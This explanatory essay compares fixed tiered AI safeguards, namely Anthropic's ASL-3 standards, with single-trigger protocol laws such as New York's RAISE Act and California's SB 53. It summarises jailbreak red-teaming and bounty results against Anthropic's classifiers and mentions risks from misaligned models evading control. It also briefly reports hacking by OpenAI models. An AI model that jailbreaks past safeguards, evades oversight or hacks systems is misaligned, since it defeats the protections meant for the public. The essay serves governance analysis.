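# Fixed safeguards for each risk level or a risk argument after one trigger: two designs for frontier AI safety rules

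## What a safety rule for frontier AI has to settle

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some may be able to help people cause deaths on a very large scale, and since 2023 companies, and then governments, have written rules about what a developer must do before releasing one. The rules follow two main designs. In one, the rule defines levels of increasing danger and specifies in advance the protections a model at each level must have. In the other, the rule sets a single test for who it covers, and the developer then writes its own safety plan or argues that the risk from its model is acceptable.

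Both designs have to handle cases where a developer's tests suggest that a new model may be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, but are inconclusive. The developer must then decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Anthropic was close to this position in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. It released the model under stronger protections than any earlier Claude model had carried, and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

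Some of those protections were deployment safeguards, which stop users from misusing a model. They included classifiers, programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of answers useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The rest were security safeguards, which stop theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without classifiers. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit slows down copying and gives the company time to notice a theft.

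Safeguards do not remove all of the danger. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's guardrails, and planned to patch them as they appeared. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough.

### Four questions

A rule that covers this case has to answer four questions:

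1. Which developers and models does it cover?
2. How dangerous is the model?
3. What protection does the model need?
4. What showing is good enough, and who accepts it?

A company's own policy covers its own models, so it hardly needs to settle which models are covered. A law needs a trigger, which is the test that determines which developers or models the rule covers. The trigger could be training compute (the amount of calculation used to make the model) or the developer's revenue. Both are fairly easy to check, but neither is closely related to specific dangers such as help with pathogens. A regulator can therefore use the trigger to identify whom to examine, but learns little else from it.

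A safety rule can use a capability threshold to classify how dangerous a model is. This is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy in force when Opus 4 came out, has one called CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. The next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Each of these levels is a tier with its own requirements.

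Knowing what a model can do is not enough to judge how safe it is to release. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Someone therefore has to choose the safeguards. A fixed safeguard standard is a set of protections, or tests of protection, written into a rule for a tier before any model reaches it. The best-known example is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which Anthropic applied to Opus 4.

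Finally, a rule has to settle who decides that the proof is good enough to proceed. This decision, called acceptance, belongs to whoever has the power to refuse. For Opus 4 that was Anthropic. Under version 2.2, the company assesses its own safeguards, decides whether they meet the standard, and proceeds if they do.

The two designs differ mainly in who chooses the protections and when. With fixed safeguards for each risk level, the rule's writers choose them before the model exists, so assigning the model a level determines which protections it needs. Under a single trigger, the developer chooses them after building the model. Much of the difficulty then lies in proving that they are adequate, because the public has only the developer's argument for its own choices and whatever scrutiny that argument gets. The other questions remain under both designs. Someone still has to judge whether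 Anthropic's classifiers are good enough for ASL-3, and a developer that writes its own argument still has to measure what its model can do.

### Where the designs come from

Tiered safeguards are familiar from microbiology, where laboratories in the United States use four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) lists separate laboratory criteria for each level. The handbook that sets out these levels, now CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, first appeared in 1984. CDC, the US public health agency, describes the handbook as advisory and names risk assessment as its core principle, reasoning that no single document could identify every combination of risk and precaution.

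The World Health Organization has moved further from fixed safeguards for each risk level. When it published its current manual, WHO (2021) contrasted the new approach with the conventional practice of equating a pathogen's risk group with a biosafety level. It gave the example of COVID-19, where staff run rapid diagnostic tests outside laboratories but riskier procedures with the same virus call for heightened controls, because the danger depends on the procedure as well as the pathogen. AI rules that set safeguards by capability alone are open to the same objection, since a model that a few vetted researchers use poses a different risk from the same model on public sale.

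The practice of requiring a risk argument comes from hazardous industries. A risk argument is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the risk from a particular model, reactor or oil platform is acceptable. A formally structured one is called a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002), a history by an official in Australia's offshore safety section, starts with Britain's nuclear plants, which need a licence under a 1965 Act and must keep an adequate safety case as a condition of the licence. The chemical industry came next. An explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site in 1974, the Seveso disaster happened in Italy two years later, and from 1984 British manufacturers had to write safety reports about their own plants. Offshore oil and gas followed only after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988.

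Wilkinson finds that all of these regimes share the principle that whoever creates a risk must control it. Only the operator knows an installation well enough to analyse what could go wrong, and the regulator's job is to challenge that analysis. This approach is appealing for AI because the developer has the model before anyone else does.

### How many thresholds, and how open the requirements

Whoever writes a safety rule for frontier AI must choose how many thresholds to set and, separately, whether to specify what the regulated party must do beyond a threshold or let that party decide. Discussions of AI rules often assume that a rule with several thresholds must have fixed requirements and that a rule with one must leave them open, but all four combinations exist.

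Britain's Power Press Regulations of 1965, which Wilkinson quotes, had one trigger and a fixed requirement. Nobody could use a power press after setting its tools unless an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The rule had no tiers for more and less dangerous presses, and nobody had to argue in writing that a press was safe. Wilkinson reports that many people credited the rules and their effective enforcement with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts anyone did the research to isolate the cause. An AI law of this type would require the same security controls for every model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

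The offshore regime has one trigger and open requirements. Every installation in British waters needs a safety case, and the operator decides how to make the installation safe. Previously, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991), inspectors enforced a rigid set of regulations that applied equally to all installations. British offshore regulation therefore moved from fixed requirements to open ones without adding risk levels, which shows that the choice between fixed and open requirements is independent of the choice between one trigger and several levels.

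Anthropic's 2025 policy combined several thresholds with fixed standards, at least for weapons. The British regime for chemical sites combines several thresholds with largely open requirements. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains it in *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*. The regulations list two quantities for each dangerous substance. A site that holds more than the lower quantity is in the lower tier, and a site that holds more than the higher quantity is in the upper tier and must do more. But operators in both tiers have the same general duty to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and they have to work out what those measures are for their own plant.

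A single policy can also combine the two designs. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses a threshold called AI R&D-4 when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic must then meet a fixed security standard, ASL-3, and also make a risk argument, called an "affirmative case", that identifies the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The likely reason for requiring both is that security engineers know a good deal about preventing theft, but nobody in 2025 could have written a reliable list of protections against a model with goals of its own.

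### A protocol, an argument, and an argument someone must accept

"Open" covers demands of very different strength. The British industrial regimes happen to show three of them.

A lower-tier chemical site must have a major accident prevention policy. HSE expects this usually to be a short, simple document that sets out what the operator wants to achieve and summarises the management system for achieving it. It is a protocol, a description of how the operator will control danger. The AI counterpart is a safety and security protocol, in which a developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the idea has since passed from company policies into two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A developer with an excellent protocol can still have a dangerous model, because the protocol only describes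 a procedure. Somebody still has to carry it out on the model at hand and look at the result.

An upper-tier site must also write a safety report showing that its arrangements for controlling major hazards are in place. The operator describes the possible accidents in detail, including their probability or the conditions that would cause them, and the measures against each. This is an argument about one particular plant, and a reader can find it wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an AI document of this type. It addresses misaligned models in high-stakes settings largely through eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

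An offshore operator must argue in a safety case that its installation is safe, and HSE must accept that case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that operating an installation without an accepted case became unlawful when a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995. For chemical sites, regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires the authority to examine the safety report and, within a reasonable time, either give the operator its conclusions or, if necessary, prohibit operation. The regulation has no step at which the authority accepts the report. If the regulator is slow or unsure, an existing chemical plant can therefore keep operating until the authority finds reason to stop it, while an offshore installation cannot operate until its case is accepted.

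Wilkinson points out that once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator's description of how it runs the installation becomes law for that installation, and departing from it is an offence. A requirement that started open therefore becomes fixed, in terms the operator wrote. He also warns against relying too much on the document, because inspectors have found poor installations whose safety cases made conditions look better than they were, and well-run ones whose cases made them look worse. A regulator therefore has to inspect the installation itself.

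Frontier AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether their safety arguments are good enough. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced version 2.2 of its safety policy with a comprehensive rewrite that relies on published Risk Reports. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal governance body, has been able to request external review of these reports and has had to approve the choice of reviewers. The right to request a review is weaker than a regulator's power to reject an argument. thezvi reads the new policy as relying on flexibility and a "strong argument", notes that the company can change it at any time, and concludes that its central principle is trust. That seems right, but Anthropic could also change its earlier fixed standards, and did, so how firmly a rule binds a developer is a separate matter from how precisely it is written.

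### Epistemic weight

Comparing the designs requires a way to describe the epistemic weight of each step, which is how much the final safety judgement depends on that step being right, given how wrong the step could plausibly be.

Someone planning when to leave for the airport relies on the departure time and the length of the drive, and a mistake of an hour about either would mean a missed flight. The departure time is printed on the booking, so the traveller is very unlikely to be wrong about it by an hour, but the drive could take forty minutes or a hundred. The guess about traffic therefore carries nearly all the epistemic weight, although the plan depends equally on both facts. The traveller can reduce that weight without improving the guess by leaving three hours early, because the traffic, though just as uncertain, no longer matters much.

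Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4. It applied the ASL-3 protections without waiting to learn whether the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. A mistake about this could cost Anthropic money and annoy legitimate users whose queries the classifiers blocked, but it could no longer leave a dangerous model with weak protection. Anthropic still had to be right that the model did not need the next tier of protections and that its classifiers and security controls would work.

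## How a ladder of fixed safeguards works in Anthropic's ASL-3 standards

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a useful example of a ladder of fixed safeguards because Anthropic moved a model up a level under it and published much of the evidence. The policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 but kept a section on ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection in a later risk report.

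Every model started on the lower rung, ASL-2, which included security that could stop most opportunistic attackers and training models to refuse harmful requests. The next rung, ASL-3, had one standard for deployment and another for security. The same criteria appear in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an unofficial copy of the October 2024 version in an online archive of AI rules, so they were about seven months old when Anthropic first applied them to a model.

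### From a new model to a decision

Before deciding whether a model needed full testing, Anthropic checked whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully tested. A model qualified if it met either of two conditions. The first was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more calculation. Effective compute has risen fourfold if a new model does as well on relevant tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute. The second was six months of accumulated improvements in getting results out of models, for example through fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks) or better prompts. Anthropic counted these in months because it had no way to measure how much they add. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment.

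A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the officer asked for it. A mistake at this stage could therefore let a dangerous model that looked much like its predecessor skip the tests meant to catch it. The six-month rule limited how long such a mistake could last.

The full assessment put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, barring surprising advances in the techniques a moderately resourced group could use to improve it. That took four showings:

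1. Threat models: a "compelling case" that Anthropic had mapped the most likely and most serious ways for people to do harm with the model, and that it had not overlooked any that carried substantial risk.
2. Evaluations: tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with a check that poor scores came from the model and not from a badly designed test.
3. Elicitation: evidence that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results. Attackers might jailbreak the model or steal it, so Anthropic had to test versions without safety training.
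4. Forecasting: an informal estimate of how much scores might rise before the next full assessment.

The biological tests for Opus 4 included several sets of virology tasks, a bioweapons acquisition uplift trial, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a system for dangerous behaviour. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The policy's baseline for CBRN-3 was what an attacker with money, up to a year and no specialist expertise could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that comparisons with this baseline are hard to make in practice.

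If Anthropic could not establish all four points, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Doubt therefore led to stronger protection, as it did for Opus 4. Anthropic then had to show, in the same way, that the model did not need ASL-4. Failing to show this would have been harder to deal with, because Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standards.

If a model was above the threshold, or Anthropic treated it as above, the company then had to write a Safeguards Report explaining how it had implemented each required standard and why it believed it had met them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, as they did on the capability assessment. If they decided to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first, but the policy did not require either body's approval. Anthropic also promised to commission an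 outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures. The reviewers had no mandate to judge the quality of the safeguards.

The policy also covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 protection that Anthropic could not provide immediately. The same two officers could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers, using a weaker model for one risky field, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure would work, Anthropic had to replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until the company met the security standard. Missing deployment safeguards did not stop training, presumably because a model in training has no public users.

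Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher steps. It also reserved the option to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without comparable protections and so put the world at serious risk. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

### What the standards asked for

The ASL-3 standards contain three kinds of criteria. Some prescribe measures that Anthropic had to take or install. Others set performance targets that the safeguards had to meet, by whatever means. The rest required Anthropic to make a compelling case, which meant persuading its readers. An inspector can confirm a measure by looking and can often test whether a target was met, but has to judge how strong an argument is.

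The deployment standard set an overall performance target. Anthropic's measures had to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and the standard listed seven criteria for showing that they did.

| Deployment criterion | What Anthropic had to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Argue that it had sufficiently mapped the ways an attacker could misuse the system catastrophically | Compelling case |
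| Defence in depth | Build a series of layers, each meant to catch what gets past the one before | Prescribed measure, with the choice of layers left open |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe | Performance target |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully added to the danger | Performance target |
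| Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly | Prescribed measure, with the choice of evidence left open |
| Trusted users | Set criteria for giving vetted users a less restricted model, with other controls that give equal assurance | Prescribed measure plus a performance target |
| Third-party environments | Document how models on partners' systems meet the other criteria | Prescribed measure |

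Red-teaming is the most important of these, because it is the main way to find out whether the layers work, but the policy set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark for it. Anthropic explained that a principled pass mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly it could spot and repair a jailbreak. That is reasonable, since safeguards that can eventually be broken can still be adequate if breaches are caught and fixed fast enough. But it means that "highly unlikely" had no agreed value when the results came in. Anthropic also noted that a model might be unable to pass if its developer released the weights, because fine-tuning can probably strip out the safeguards. A company that applied this standard honestly would therefore have great difficulty publishing the weights of a CBRN-3 model.

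The security standard also started from a performance target, that Anthropic be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy counted hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques as in scope. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new kinds of attack from previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would add little to what such groups could already do.

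Version 2.2 only partly covered the threat from employees. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights or the ability to request temporary access. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that the weapons threats it had in mind involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. The exclusion also affects protection against outsiders, because a criminal group may break in through an employee's account. The policy does not make clear whether insiders include people who work for a cloud company that hosts the weights.

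| Security criterion | What Anthropic had to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Follow good practice in linking threats, assets and lines of attack, and plan for revisions | Prescribed measure |
| Perimeters and access controls | Build strong barriers around the weights, probably including encryption, physical security and limits on access | Prescribed measure |
| Lifecycle security | Secure the software and hardware used to develop models | Prescribed measure |
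| Monitoring | Watch for threats, test for weaknesses and set traps for intruders | Prescribed measure |
| Resourcing | Invest enough in security, which Anthropic expected to take roughly 5-10% of employees | Prescribed measure, with an approximate figure |
| Existing guidance | Align with published security standards where appropriate | Prescribed measure |
| Audits | Plan audits of the programme and report findings to management | Prescribed measure |
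| Third-party environments | Document how partners' systems meet the criteria | Prescribed measure |

The security list is much more concrete than the deployment list, probably because computer security has long had published standards to copy, whereas in 2024 hardly anyone had defended a chatbot against determined jailbreakers. Most of its entries are still categories of work, so two companies could both have "strong perimeters" and differ greatly in how hard they are to steal from. The only number in the list is the staffing figure, which measures effort rather than how much protection that effort provides.

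### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches the company's measures to each criterion. The deployment safeguards focused on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic's experts thought that a novice would need repeated help over weeks or months, so the company worried much less about tricks that yield one answer. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic said they did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only in isolated cases or to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

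To build the classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but closely related to the danger. It generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. At launch these classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold is broader.

Slower monitoring programs backed up the classifiers by analysing conversations more thoroughly afterwards. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some blocking. A bug bounty paid people to report universal jailbreaks, with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen credentials, especially those of exempt customers.

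Besides limiting outgoing data for security, Anthropic required anyone who wanted access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access expired automatically. Company computers could run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code needed extra review. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of the staff, just inside the expected range, and Anthropic counted this as fulfilling its commitment.

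Much of this followed a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 and described as non-binding. The plan's four layers of deployment safeguards (access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and rapid response) were all present in May 2025. But the plan did not mention the limit on outgoing data, which Anthropic later singled out as its most unusual security control. If Anthropic had made the 2024 plan the standard, it could have complied without that limit.

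### What the tests found

In the largest test, a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Anthropic calculated that, at that rate, the top bounty would pay a skilled attacker $520 an hour. In an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues (2025), 405 invited attackers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours on another early version, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

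A grader told participants in the public challenge how good their answers were, which is help that a terrorist would lack. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question. But the classifiers that Anthropic released were smaller than those in the challenge, aimed to block fewer innocent questions, and guarded against biological rather than chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the released versions might be less robust. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can work, but much weaker evidence about the system that protected Opus 4.

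A successful jailbreak may still produce poor answers. Graders in the challenge gave points for correct technical details. Across the eight questions, successful jailbreaks averaged about 4.8 points, against 7.0 for a model without safeguards. The jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on one question, 4.8 to 4.4, although Anthropic describes the scores without safeguards as consistently much higher. Anthropic acknowledges that participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed, so the gap probably overstates how much a jailbreak worsens the model's answers.

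A small uplift trial tested the same idea on people. Anthropic gave 24 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with internet search, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model. The unguarded model's clear advantage over the jailbroken one is more informative, but the trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others reduce a model's usefulness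 as much.

Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers it was about to release. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. They blocked less of two public sets of biology questions, 64.6% and 72.3%, but those sets leave out the most dangerous material, so Anthropic did not expect or want to block everything. The tested classifiers were closer to the released product than those in the public challenge, but the tests mostly replayed known attacks. People also attacked the near-final system, through the bounty and other red-teaming, and found several working jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it had effective fixes.

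How fast Anthropic can make such fixes matters as much as how rarely it needs them. To test its speed, the company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the older half, trained a classifier on those variations, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. False alarms also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

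The public evidence on security is thinner. Anthropic says that it simulates attacks on its own systems and that outside auditors suggested important improvements to an early design, but it gives no figures on how the controls performed.

### How fixed the standard was

Before Opus 4 existed, Anthropic had decided what level of protection a CBRN-3 model needed and had mostly settled which attackers must be kept from stealing it. Anthropic could still argue that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it would have had to change the policy to argue that a model above the threshold was safe enough with ASL-2 protection because very few people want to build biological weapons.

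The standard gave Anthropic much more discretion in judging whether the new safeguards were good enough. Anthropic accepted that people could reasonably read "robust to persistent attempts" in several ways, and said that nobody could put a well-grounded number on the risk. It chose a "largely qualitative" reading, under which it had to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. Its case for not demanding perfection is sound, because the standard's requirement for quick repairs implies that some breaches will happen. But "significant obstacles" is a weaker test than the red-teaming criterion, which requires evidence that attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently.

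Anthropic's final argument depended on how long jailbreaks would be available. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a three-month weapons project, an attacker would therefore have such a jailbreak for at most 9 to 18 days. Someone who needs advice whenever an experiment fails would struggle, but someone who can save up questions might need only a few of those days. Anthropic thought the first kind of attacker much more likely. It also acknowledged that a novice might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without the model, and that it had less assurance against this.

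So Anthropic relied largely on its threat model to conclude from the test results that deployment was safe enough. The threat model was the one deployment criterion that explicitly called for a compelling case. Anthropic published a summary of it but kept the details internal to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders could examine the red-teaming figures, but not all of Anthropic's reasons for considering them sufficient.

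Monitoring after release had a similar gap. The standard required Anthropic to say in advance what evidence would show that the system was working. Anthropic listed seven things to watch, including public jailbreaks and black-market prices higher than its bounties, but gave no figure at which any of them would count as a failure. It promised that the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days if a change could materially weaken its argument.

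Outside experts have since attacked the classifiers as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor system, credits the British and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI in its acknowledgements with red-teaming various versions.

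## One trigger and a protocol the developer writes

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is the clearest example of a rule that sets one trigger and leaves the safeguards to the developer. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025 and the governor signed it on 19 December, according to *NY S06953* (2025), a page on the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. New York rewrote the act in March 2026, but the June version is still worth reading closely because it has several parts that lawmakers later dropped.

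### What the June text required

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations if the compute for the final training run cost more than $100 million at average US cloud prices. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, and it exempted universities doing academic research.

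A separate clause covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. Without that clause, a company could have moved much of a frontier model's ability into a cheaper model that the act did not cover.

The act accounted for danger, which none of these tests measures, by requiring the developer to guard against critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a CBRN weapon or through a model that commits a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Harm done by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or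 better precautions could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to:

- describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if they worked;
- describe reasonable cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated actors;
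- describe in detail how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including whether people could misuse or modify the model and whether it could evade control;
- enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act;
- name senior staff responsible for compliance.

The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect things like trade secrets and public safety, and give the attorney general a nearly complete copy on request. It also had to review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

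The list leaves out almost everything that Anthropic tried to settle in its ASL-3 standards. It has no capability thresholds or tiers, and it names no safeguard that a model must have. A developer could have written a system of tiers as elaborate as Anthropic's, or a few pages on why its ordinary precautions were enough. The act did not require anyone to approve the protocol before release.

But the June text did prohibit large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required them to put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent such a risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under strict liability, presumably because it made no exception for a developer that had followed its protocol carefully and honestly believed its model was safe. The attorney general could have argued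 in court that the protocol was too weak for the model, but a judge would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, because the text didn't define it.

An earlier draft, which the New York State Senate printed a week before the final version, would have made protocols easier to enforce. It required developers to "specify" their protections, while the final text requires them to "describe" them. The draft also required enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether the developer had followed the protocol, and an independent audit every year. Those last two requirements were removed before the legislature voted.

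### From California to New York and back

The form came from SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill had the same main trigger of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and the same name for the document. It required the protocol before training began and barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people would use them in high-risk settings.

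Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a protocol, which it calls a frontier AI framework. It does not ban releasing a dangerous model. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's models that came to light in July 2026, and that Wiener considers the narrowing a mistake.

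New York then moved closer to California's approach. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the June text and instead requires a framework from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It also cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their former size: a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's guide for clients, presents the revenue test, the lower fines and a delay to January 2027 as the three changes. It does not mention the most important change, the removal of the ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the ban was dropped in negotiations between Governor Kathy Hochul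 and the legislature.

| Law | Who must write the document | Document | Ban on unreasonably risky releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety and security protocol, before training | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Developers of such models that have spent over $100 million on compute in total | Safety and security protocol, before deployment | Yes |
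| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Frontier AI framework | No |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | No |

The revenue test changes which developers are exempt from writing a framework. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and be exempt, although it would still have to publish basic facts about the model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The distillation clause is also gone.

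The amended act lists ten subjects that a framework must address "in detail", including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies safeguards once it has test results, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risk from models it uses internally. Morrison Foerster calls the framework duties in the two states identical. According to the encyclopedia article, they differ because California requires only the developer's "approach" to each subject. The difference could matter in a lawsuit over a very short framework, but neither wording specifies how strong a developer's safeguards must be.

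New York's amendment also states that the thresholds "may include" several tiers. A developer can therefore choose whether to define a full set of risk levels, even though the law has only one trigger. If it does define them, the law requires it to follow them.

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has to comply with it yet, and the only experience of enforcement comes from California. Federal law could still displace both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), and a month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, was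 still calling for federal regulation.

### What the state can check

Suppose a developer's framework promises that biologists will spend 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards of every new model. The biologists put in the 100 hours and get past the safeguards easily. The company releases the model anyway, because its framework has no rule for that result. Under the June text, New York's attorney general could have argued that the release created an unreasonable risk. Under the amended text she would probably have no case, since the company did what it had promised. But if the biologists had stopped after 60 hours, she could seek a fine even if they had found nothing wrong.

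The amended act lets the attorney general seek penalties if a large developer does not publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Some reporting duties also carry penalties. The attorney general can check whether a framework exists and covers the ten subjects, and compare what the company did with what it wrote. The framework must explain how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release, so a company can be penalized for skipping that review but not, under this act, for reaching a foolish conclusion in it.

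The rule on false statements covers a little more. If a developer announced that its classifiers were robust while its own tests showed the opposite, the state could act without proving that the classifiers fell below any standard. But the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it mainly catches dishonest developers, not those that are honest but badly wrong.

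The operator of a lower-tier British chemical site also writes its own policy, but it has a general duty to prevent major accidents whatever the policy contains. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act imposed a similar duty on developers in addition to requiring a protocol. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require the document without that duty, so the only safety standard left to enforce is the developer's own.

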